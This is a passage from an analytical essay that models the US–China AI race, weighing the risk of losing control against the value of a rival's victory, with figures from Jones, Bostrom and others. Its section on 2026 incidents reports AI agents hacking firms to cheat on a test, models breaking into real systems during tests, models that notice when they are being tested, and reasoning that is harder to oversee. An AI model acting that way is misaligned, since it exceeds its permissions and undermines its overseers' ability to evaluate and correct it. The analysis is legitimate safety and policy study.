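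Williams's estimate is the only one in the table that assumes something like a race. With this estimate as p_o and v at 0.8, racing would be worth 0.30, and ceding would be better unless China's risk was above 62.5 per cent. But Williams did not specify who wins, and somebody who thinks unregulated development will probably kill everyone within three years is unlikely to think a Chinese project would be much safer. On LeCun's estimate, racing would be justified for almost anyone who prefers their own side's victory.

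People who volunteer such numbers in public are not a random sample. Researchers often choose to work on AI safety because they already think the danger is great. Coxon suspects a bias in the other direction, writing that many executives tone down their language in the press to sound sensible. These possible biases don't show that anyone's estimate is wrong, but they are reasons not to treat a count of famous names as a measurement.

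### Tests and incidents in 2026

When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, he gave two reasons for his increased worry. One was the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. The other was an attack involving the AI company Hugging Face. Smith describes it as a swarm of AI agents hacking various companies to cheat on a test.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour by its own Claude models, which had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet, and the models continued despite signs that the environment was real. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

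In November, Anthropic rated as low the risk that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, would behave unsafely when the stakes are high. It added that the model often identifies its situation as a possible test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December that such models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

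A "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 applies to a system that people can still correct and switch off. Nobody can run a similar test on a superintelligence, because none exists, and a test that went wrong could itself be the catastrophe. Engineers can estimate aircraft crash rates by counting past crashes, but nobody can estimate p_o this way, because it is the probability of an event that can happen only once.

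Even for present models, good test results put only a loose upper limit on the risk. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test situations without trying to escape. By a standard rule of statistics, its true rate of escape attempts could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it would make about 3,000 attempts in a million similar situations in use. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

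Incidents can shift an estimate that somebody already holds. Suppose a person gives a 10 per cent chance that the builder of a superintelligence will lose control of it. If she thinks the break-ins of 2026 were twice as likely in a world where control will eventually fail as in one where it will hold, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and her estimate rises to 18 per cent. If she thinks such incidents were just as likely in either world, because all new technology has accidents, her estimate stays at 10 per cent. The evidence doesn't determine how much more likely the incidents were in one world than in the other, so people who disagree about that can draw different conclusions from the same incidents.

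Such evidence may also matter less than it seems to for the choice between racing and ceding, because if the incidents show that AI is hard to control, China will find it hard too. When both sides' risk rises from 10 to 18 per cent, at a v of 0.8, racing falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and ceding falls from 0.72 to about 0.66. Racing is still better by about 0.16, compared with 0.18 before. A joint pause with an n of 0.85, however, goes from being worse than racing to being better. News that AI is dangerous therefore strengthens the case for an agreement much more than the case for dropping out, unless the danger comes specifically from American haste.

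### How much a race adds to the risk

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of a real risk that capabilities accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories know how their companies work, and several hold senior posts, so the statement is good evidence that competition limits caution. It contains no estimate of how much danger this pressure adds.

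Greenblatt and niplav, whose estimates appeared earlier, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert each estimated the risk under both more and less careful conditions. If the lower figure in each pair were p_r and the higher one p_o, racing would be worthwhile only if the increase from p_r to p_o were smaller than (1 − v)(1 − p_r).

| Estimate | Lower-risk condition | Higher-risk condition | Increase | Acceptable increase at v = 0.8 |
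|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 2% (slow progress) | 10% (rapid progress) | 8 points | 20 points |
| niplav | 45% (no race) | 60% (mostly from races) | 15 points | 11 points |
| Greenblatt | 7% (strong cooperation, ten years of safety work) | 75% (almost no effort on safety) | 68 points | 19 points |

The median expert's figures would favour racing, and the other two pairs would favour ceding. But none of the pairs compares an American race with an American withdrawal. In the panel's slow scenario AI remains an assistant, so much of the increase in risk probably comes from having more powerful AI rather than from building it in a hurry. Greenblatt's figures are for two extremes. The true difference is probably well below 68 points, because ceding would not in itself bring ten years of international cooperation and racing need not mean abandoning safety altogether, but it could still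 be above or below 19.

### Is China more likely to lose control?

Some governments can decide whether to race without knowing their rival's risk of losing control. If the United States is sure to win a race and its v is 0.8, racing is better than ceding whenever its own risk is below 20 per cent, even if China would certainly keep control. A US government that took its own risk to be 16.2 per cent, the mean from Grace and colleagues, could therefore ignore Chinese safety practice. If it accepted Irving's 50 per cent instead, it should race only if China's risk was above 37.5 per cent, so it would need to know a good deal about Chinese laboratories.

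Published ratings favour the leading American companies. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices. In the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu both failed. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which puts firms from a less open business culture at a disadvantage. Meta and xAI each received a D, so p_o depends partly on which American company wins the race. No company in either country scored above a D on its plans for keeping control of AI smarter than people.

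In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee published version 2.0 of the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists the loss of human control among the risks of AI and makes preventing it a guiding principle. The framework is guidance, not law, and a stated principle is weak evidence of what a laboratory will do under pressure. Smith thinks China still needs to become properly scared. On the American side, Rendall and colleagues point to the Trump administration's promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Neither government's official language helps much in estimating how well its engineers could control a superintelligence.

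Even completely accurate ratings of current practice would be an imperfect guide to p_r, because conditions would change if the United States ceded. Chinese laboratories would have more time, but they would also have to deal with the most dangerous systems before American companies did. niplav assumed that the extra time would matter more.

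## How bad a rival's victory would be

A government that knew exactly how careful Chinese laboratories were would still have to decide how much it minded a safe Chinese victory. People base that judgement, v, partly on beliefs about what the winner could and would do, and those beliefs can be wrong. Someone who sets v at 0.2 because they expect China to conquer the world should raise it if conquest turns out to be impossible.

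### Does losing mean subjection?

People who assign a very low v usually expect self-improving AI to turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that advocates of racing seem to imagine a threshold, where whoever crosses it can dominate everyone who has not. Dominance may instead depend on how far ahead one side is. A state at capability level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind.

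A lead that long may be hard to get. If each further gain takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. Theft would also be hard to prevent. On a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a strong state's best spies, AI companies are thought to be at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms could still produce a runaway lead, and call the question open. They think losing the race would be much less terrible if nobody gained a decisive advantage, because the other nations could resist the winner together and might catch up.

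The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would be enough against a well-armed nuclear state. His paper appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape retaliation, an attacker must either destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used or stop them all from arriving. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it. The defender can make it harder by using decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or even moving missile submarines into large lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country, as drugs are.

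Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population, 7 per cent of America's and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, the United States could fall far behind China in AI and still keep its own government.

Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but Rendall and colleagues think the uncertainty goes much further. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't justify confidence in the opposite one. Even if Fearon is right, the losses could be serious. He expects AI to help states take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and mentions a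 Chinese attack on Taiwan. A country that is safe from invasion may also lose allies and influence.

Mateusz adds that states often fail to impose their will on much weaker opponents. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off outsiders with Stone Age technology. But industrial countries leave the islanders alone largely because they have little to gain there and think using force would be wrong. A winner with fewer scruples could do more with the same advantage, and people who fear a Chinese victory expect China to have fewer.

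Even a winner with a real lead has to use it before it runs out. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning. If the United States won by a year, and the shock made China race in earnest, the United States could spend that year hacking Chinese AI projects, bombing them, or buying China off with a share of the technology. It could also do nothing and enjoy rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern expects governments to choose the easiest option.

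The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow during those years, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but no president was going to do that. A Chinese government with a one-year lead in AI would also have to choose between attacking its rival and risking the loss of its lead. Americans can take comfort from this precedent only if they think the Chinese government would be as reluctant to attack as their own was.

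The less decisive a victory is likely to be, the less a country loses by coming second. Suppose an American scores a decisive American victory at 100 and a decisive Chinese one at 20. If neither side can dominate, she scores America being ahead at 80 and China being ahead at 70. Loss of control still scores 0, and the rival's risk of it is 15 per cent.

| Chance that a victory is decisive | American victory | Chinese victory | v | Break-even own risk against ceding |
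|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 50% | 90 | 45 | 0.50 | 57.5% |
| 25% | 85 | 57.5 | 0.68 | 42.5% |
| 0% | 80 | 70 | 0.88 | 26% |

She dislikes Chinese domination equally in every row, so the rows differ only in what she thinks a victory would allow. Her estimate of p_o need not fall when she thinks a victory would allow less. As Mateusz points out, an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without enabling its owner to reorder the world without unacceptable losses. Racing would then be just as dangerous, with less to gain from winning.

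Governments will act on their beliefs about how bad a rival's victory would be, even if those beliefs are wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a state could attack because it fears a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming first strike, even though such a strike may be impossible.

### What the party might do with the power

People who think China could dominate the world still disagree about what it would do. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes several things a Chinese victory might mean. China might overthrow Western governments, or other countries might adopt its institutions and culture. Or the Chinese Communist Party might only make itself safe from an American attempt to overthrow it, which would harm most Americans very little and put v close to 1.

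Panickssery thinks most warnings assume that China would overthrow other governments, and calls this unfounded because China has never attacked a country it does not border. But the Yuan dynasty invaded Japan and Java in the thirteenth century, though it was arguably Mongol rather than Chinese. Modern China has fought its neighbours India and Vietnam. It has also never had a decisive advantage over the other great powers, so its restraint towards them may have been prudence.

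The main argument for a low v is that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Dictatorships have usually fallen because the army changed sides, the population rebelled or a foreign power defeated them. A ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would have much less to fear from any of these. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but consider the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable. In the forum debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one contributor points to the repression of Tibet, Hong Kong and above all Xinjiang as evidence of how the CCP treats people already in its power.

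In his essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney expects something milder. He argues that governments rule harshly when they fear losing power, so a party that everyone knew could not be overthrown might tolerate more criticism. Small drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to suppress opinions in advance. He is far from confident about this, because entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control and free speech that can change nothing may not be worth much.

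Delaney also expects people to live fairly well. Central planning has worked badly in the past, but a superintelligence might process enough information to compete with markets, and it would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine. He gives little weight to the persecution of minorities because they would be a tiny share of the trillions of beings who might one day exist. The arithmetic is right, but the persecution matters to v mainly as evidence of how the rulers treat people who are inconvenient to them, and anyone could become inconvenient in a future those rulers controlled completely.

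Delaney most fears a pleasant future that falls far short of the best one. He thinks most of the moral progress of recent centuries, such as growing concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals, began in the West, and that a pluralistic society is more likely to make further progress. Under the party, one or a few leaders would decide the purpose of everyone's future. He blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more pluralistic.

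This can justify a low v even if everyone under Chinese rule would be comfortable, but only for someone with high hopes for the United States. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 and a merely pleasant one 10. If an American victory has a 20 per cent chance of leading to the excellent future and a Chinese victory has a 5 per cent chance, the American victory is worth 28 and the Chinese one 14.5, so v is 0.52. If the chances are 2 and 1 per cent, the values are 11.8 and 10.9, and v is 0.92. Someone who thinks nearly every government would fail to bring about the excellent future therefore has little reason to care which one wins.

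### Would an American victory be much better?

Because v compares the two victories, doubts about the United States raise it as much as confidence in China does. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Fearon writes that if AI really gave its owner godlike powers, racing for it would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to let people trust even their own government with it. This is a problem for advocates of racing, whose case requires AI to be powerful enough to threaten American independence but not American democracy.

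The usual reply is that the United States has courts, a free press and elections. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* adds that Americans would get several chances to change direction while AI was transforming their economy, and the Chinese might get none. This is an advantage if the transition spans several elections. If a president or a company gained control of a superintelligence within months, that might happen before the next election.

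Some people think ordinary citizens would be better off under the party. Joseph Chu, commenting on Delaney's essay, expects Western capitalism to leave the owners of AI companies with everything and everyone else with an allowance the owners could withdraw. He thinks a still nominally communist party might share the wealth, though he admits it might keep it for itself. Xi Jinping's record offers some support for both possibilities. He has campaigned for "common prosperity" and against corruption, but he also opposes what he calls "welfarism" and tells young people that hardship builds character. Nobody could force him to be more generous, though he might become so once machines did the work.

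The simplest argument for a high v is that extinction is much worse than living under a foreign dictatorship. People under a dictatorship still have friends, children and ordinary pleasures, and their descendants may one day be free, whereas extinction is permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would make their case against racing stronger than they present it. niplav's values of 0.80 and 0.85 for a safe Chinese victory also fit this view.

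### Futures worse than extinction

The argument fails for anyone who fears a future with so much suffering that having no future at all would be better. People usually cite this fear as a reason to keep the party from winning, but Wei Dai, the commenter who leans slightly towards a Chinese-led future, applied it to the West. He argued that far more people in the West than in China believe that certain acts and even thoughts deserve eternal divine punishment, and that some of them might want to use a superintelligence to carry it out.

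David Althaus replied with results from a survey he and Clare Harris had conducted in several countries. They asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". About 16–19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with about 10–14 per cent of Americans. On the main measure, respondents counted only if they agreed with the statement about hell, chose "forever" from a list of eleven durations, and thought that at least 1 per cent of people deserved such punishment.

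The results come from 1,084 of the original 2,980 respondents. Althaus and Harris excluded the rest, including those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave impossible birth years. Dai found a table that seemed to show a quarter of Chinese respondents condemning at least 58 per cent of humanity to unbearable pain forever, and he suspected that many of them had answered at random. Althaus explained that the table included the inattentive respondents, and that without them the figure fell from 58 to 10 per cent. Dai took the size of the drop as a sign that the Chinese respondents had been less careful than the American and British ones, so even the filtered Chinese answers might be less reliable. Harris replied that the headline result was much the same with or without the filters.

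Random answers probably do not explain the result. If half the possible answers to the statement about hell express agreement, a person answering at random has a one in two chance of agreeing and a one in eleven chance of choosing "forever". Fewer than 5 per cent of such people would do both, so they would lower the Chinese figure. People who agree with everything and always pick the last option would raise it, and the filters may not have caught all of them.

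Even if the figures are accurate, they should hardly change anyone's v. The two countries differ by somewhere between 2 and 9 percentage points, and a random sample of citizens would not control a superintelligence in either. If Delaney is right that one or a few leaders would hold power in China, only their opinions would matter, and nobody surveyed them. Still, the survey undermines Dai's suggestion that belief in eternal punishment is a reason to prefer a Chinese victory.

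A small chance of such a future has a large effect on v. Suppose it would be 50 times as bad as an ordinary safe American victory is good. If a Chinese victory would otherwise be worth 0.8, a 1 per cent chance that it leads to such a future cuts its value to 0.29. But if an American victory has a 0.7 per cent chance of leading there too, it is worth only 0.64, and v is 0.45. If the chance is 2 per cent for both countries, either victory is worse than extinction. Anyone who believed that should not want either country to build the system, however safe its engineers could make it.

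### Bad values and poor control are different problems

Many reasons for preferring an American victory concern the chance that China loses control of its AI, and so have nothing to do with v. The forum debates freely mix these reasons with ones that concern v.

| Reason for preferring an American victory | Input it affects |
|---|---|
| The party represses minorities and dissidents | v |
| One or a few leaders would decide everyone's future | v |
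| Fewer Chinese organisations study the control of superintelligence | p_r |
| Censorship could hide early accidents | p_r |
| Voters, courts and journalists can restrain an American project | v and p_o |
| A country well ahead can spend some of its lead on safety | p_o |

Anyone who counts the same concern in both v, the value of a rival's safe victory, and the rival's risk of losing control will race too readily. If a government values a safe Chinese victory at 0.8 and sees a 25 per cent chance that China loses control, ceding is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the break-even own risk is 40 per cent. But if the government has already lowered v to 0.6 because it thinks Chinese laboratories are careless, multiplying by 0.75 counts that carelessness twice. Ceding then appears to be worth 0.45, and the threshold rises to 55 per cent.

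The earlier split from *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* is the clearest attempt to keep the two apart. It attributes two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher takeover risk and three-fifths to a worse future, though the anonymous author offered these proportions only as a "maybe". When another participant asked whether "takeover" included the party using AI to seize the world, the author said it meant only takeover by misaligned AI, so conquest by an obedient Chinese system belongs to the three-fifths. The evidence on p_r is less one-sided than these debates often suggest. One contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asked where to find China's equivalents of the West's AI safety institutes, independent evaluators and protesting employees. Another replied with a 2024 Concordia AI report, which shows that Chinese experts discuss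 AI safety, sometimes including the risk of extinction, though less prominently than Americans do. Chu mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, met a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, and that Hinton thought China more likely than the United States to act on it. If Hinton is right, p_r may be lower than American critics think, but a party that kept its AI under firm control could still use it to rule badly.

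### The view from Beijing

For the Chinese government, v is the value of a safe American victory, and American writing about the race gives it reasons to set v low. According to Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner seems to assume that a victorious United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. Panickssery finds a similar idea in a passage by Dario Amodei, which treats a Chinese victory as bad because it would put the regime beyond American reach. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to win in order to remove him from power.

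An ordinary Chinese citizen might not mind that as much, but party leaders will make the decision, and they could lose their power and perhaps their freedom. China is also behind, so suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it races. The American project would run a 15 per cent risk if left alone and 25 per cent if China raced against it. With the earlier formula for a race that the state may lose, China's break-even risk depends on v as follows:

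| Value of an American victory to Beijing | China's break-even own risk against ceding |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |

A Chinese government that put its own risk at 40 per cent would race in the first case and stay out in the other two. The United States can therefore affect China's decision without changing anyone's technology. Talk of regime change moves China towards the first case, and a credible promise to leave the party in power would move it towards the other two.

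Such a promise is hard to believe, since nobody could hold the winner to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is most plausible when a state cannot convince its rivals that it won't use AI to dominate them. If Fearon is right, however, neither the Chinese nor the American government needs to trust the other's promise, because its own nuclear weapons would keep it in power after the other's victory. Each government could then set v fairly high and would have less reason to race, as long as it believed that its weapons still worked.

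## Whose gains and losses are counted

Party leaders in Beijing have more to fear from an American victory than ordinary Chinese citizens do, and some Americans likewise have more to fear from a Chinese victory than others. Two Americans could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much misalignment risk to accept in order to win, because one counts gains and losses that the other leaves out.

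Suppose everyone agrees that China would run a 15 per cent risk of losing control if the United States ceded. A joint pause would last ten years, after which the two countries would build superintelligence together at a risk of 7 per cent, Greenblatt's figure for strong cooperation and ten years of safety work. Four evaluators might score these options as follows:

| Evaluator | v | Break-even own risk against ceding | n | Break-even own risk against a joint pause |
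|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that values its own power | 0.2 | 83% | 0.56 | 44% |
| A citizen who values survival and freedom | 0.6 | 49% | 0.95 | 5% |
| Someone who counts only people now alive | 0.95 | 19% | 0.86 | 14% |
| Someone who counts all future generations | 0.5 | 57.5% | 0.93 | 7% |

The state strongly wants to avoid being subordinate to China. It values shared control at 0.6 times sole control, and the 7 per cent risk reduces that to 0.56. The citizen expects to live another 40 years and wants to be free. Under Chinese dominance she would lose some of her freedom but keep her life. A pause would guarantee ten of her years and put only the other thirty at risk.

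The third evaluator expects superintelligence to cure ageing. Chinese cures would work as well as American ones, so v is high, but about 8 per cent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year pause. The fourth evaluator considers ten years a negligible part of the future. But Party rule might affect all of that future, and this evaluator thinks the future would be half as good under it.

The state would still rather race than pause if its own system carried a 40 per cent risk of misalignment, although its citizen would want a pause at any risk above 5 per cent. The third evaluator sees little difference between the pause, worth 0.86, and ceding, worth 0.81. If the pause lasted twenty years with the same 7 per cent risk, about a sixth of the people now alive would die before it ended, and the pause would be worth less than 0.80. The third evaluator would then rather let China build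 the system now than have everybody wait.

### How much risk wealth is worth

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and decides how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. A person's welfare is

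u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1.

Here c is consumption, with today's level set at 1. Death is worth 0, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and therefore how risk-averse people are about money. Someone with a high γ gains little from becoming richer, so they will take little risk to do so.

Jones starts by valuing a year of life at six times a year's consumption, the American figure that Currie also uses. People value their lives more as they get richer, so this multiple rises. The planner should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, because the 1 per cent risk of losing those lives then offsets the 10 per cent that the AI adds to consumption.

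If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and people must become 55 times richer before they reach that point. This takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. Welfare is then 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would raise welfare by only a sixth, so it cannot justify a large risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1.

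In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, and a society that refuses the AI keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because a second century of life is about as good as the first, whereas each addition to wealth brings less benefit than the last. In the last column, the yearly death rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because Jones discounts later years, this makes the future only a third more valuable, but that is enough to justify a 25 per cent risk without any extra wealth.

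Jones's planner also counts people who are not yet born, and giving them more weight can lower or raise the limit. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same. If the AI halves death rates, the extra weight raises the limit from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. The increase assumes that a society that refuses the AI now never gets the medicine that halves death rates. If it could get the same medicine a few decades later at a lower risk, a planner who cared about distant generations would wait.

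Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause to the model and, after correcting an error in the code, found cases in which some delay is best. Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would set lower limits on acceptable risk.

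### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, an analogy he prefers to the Russian roulette that critics often invoke. The operation may kill the patient, but he will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

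He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 per cent.

Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. Bostrom allows for this risk aversion by setting γ to 0.26 and applying it to years of life instead of consumption. This makes 1,400 years about 14 times as good as 40, instead of 35 times, but lowers the limit only to 93 per cent. Risk aversion matters much less here than in Jones's model because the possible gain is so much larger.

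The patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 to give people an average of 40 years. At 170,000 deaths a day the real rate is about 1 in 130, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this comes to about 19 per cent. A society that starts at 20 per cent should therefore wait eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent should wait nine years. If the risk halves each year, both should wait until it is about 3 per cent, which takes two and a half to four years.

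The best time to launch also depends on which living people are counted. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula implies launching once it reaches 54 per cent for someone with 8 years left to live, and 13 per cent for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to launch early, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should also favour an earlier launch. He rejects the view that life beyond about seventy adds little, which would justify a much longer wait. He argues that people dislike old age mostly for its illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure.

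In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. Another reader pointed out that the first model's reasoning would equally justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that a higher life expectancy does not make a risk acceptable.

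The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the calculation also misrepresents living people, because most of them would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live a thousand years. He argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He may well be right about what people would say, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's premises about ageing could reply that most people have never seriously considered the offer.

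### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper, but says he does not endorse this as a complete moral view. He argued in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

For someone who counts every future generation equally, deaths from ageing hardly affect the timing, because other people will be born. The main danger in waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, and safety research again cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. By the same reasoning, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20 per cent, instead of eight months. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could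 be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept more risk.

Even a little concern for future people changes Bostrom's answer. One forum participant recalculated it for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the case where his answer was an eight-month wait, these people would wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent.

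Another participant doubted that people care even that much, since birth rates are falling and governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant ones. But people can care much less about future people than about their own families and still think it matters whether any exist. The recalculation requires only this weaker concern, so Bostrom's short delays are a poor guide for most people, including many who wouldn't call themselves altruists.

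### When a rival will build anyway

Jones and Bostrom both compare building AI with waiting, so their risk limits, which equal 1 − n, apply when the alternative is a pause. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that adjusts Jones's model, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, which its author calls "a big if!" If a rival will build AI anyway, the limit also depends on the rival's risk and on v, which depends on whether the rival would share the benefits.

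If the rival shares nothing and otherwise leaves the loser alone, the loser lives as it would have without superintelligence, so v equals n. If the rival shares everything and the loser doesn't mind who won, v is 1. With the rival's risk at 15 per cent, the limits become:

| Model | Limit if nobody else builds | Against ceding, if the rival shares nothing | Against ceding, if the rival shares everything |
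|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 19% | 15% |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | 98% | 15% |

The prospect of a longer life is therefore a reason to want somebody to build superintelligence, but a reason to race only if the rival would keep the cures to itself. An American who accepts Bostrom's 97 per cent and expects China to sell its medicines abroad should stop racing once the risk of misalignment reaches about 15 per cent, unless she has political reasons to fear a Chinese victory. These figures need no further correction for risk aversion, because v and n already reflect the gambles a person would accept.

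A rival also changes how long the leader must run its AI. Currie adds a rival to Jones's first model, with γ at 1, and assumes that the loser consumes 30 per cent less than the winner. When the leader has run its AI for the 40 years that Jones's planner would choose, the follower would accept about a 3.5 per cent risk of extinction to avoid that loss. The leader can stop there only if the follower would need at least 3.6 more years of AI use to overtake it, at a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year. With a smaller lead, it must continue until both sides are so rich that the follower no longer thinks winning is worth the extra risk.

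Bostrom does consider competition when he turns from his models to policy. He warns that a pause could shift the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, and he prefers that the front-runner use its own lead to work on safety. He would have it move quickly until it has a deployable system and then pause briefly, because researchers learn most once they can study the system itself. In several of his scenarios, research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three and a half months after that point and 25 per cent for the next year. A risk of 20 per cent would fall to 14 per cent after the first period and to between 10 and 11 per cent after the second. An American lead of six to nine months would cover the first period but not all of the second. If the two countries were level, Bostrom thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed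 time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

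## Thresholds that leaders, scholars and the public have stated

Jones and Bostrom derive their limits from models, while others have stated a limit directly or revealed something about it through the risks they were willing to accept. The best-known case comes from the making of the atomic bomb.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked what its heat would do to the air. If nitrogen nuclei fused, the energy they released might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the fire could spread around the world. The hydrogen in the oceans might burn in the same way. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date this visit to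 1942, while Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* dates it to July 1943. The earlier date fits better with the recollection of Hans Bethe, who attended the Berkeley meeting.

The novelist Pearl S. Buck made the story public in 1959, after interviewing Compton for a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the main passages. Compton told her it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had exceeded about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower and the project continued.

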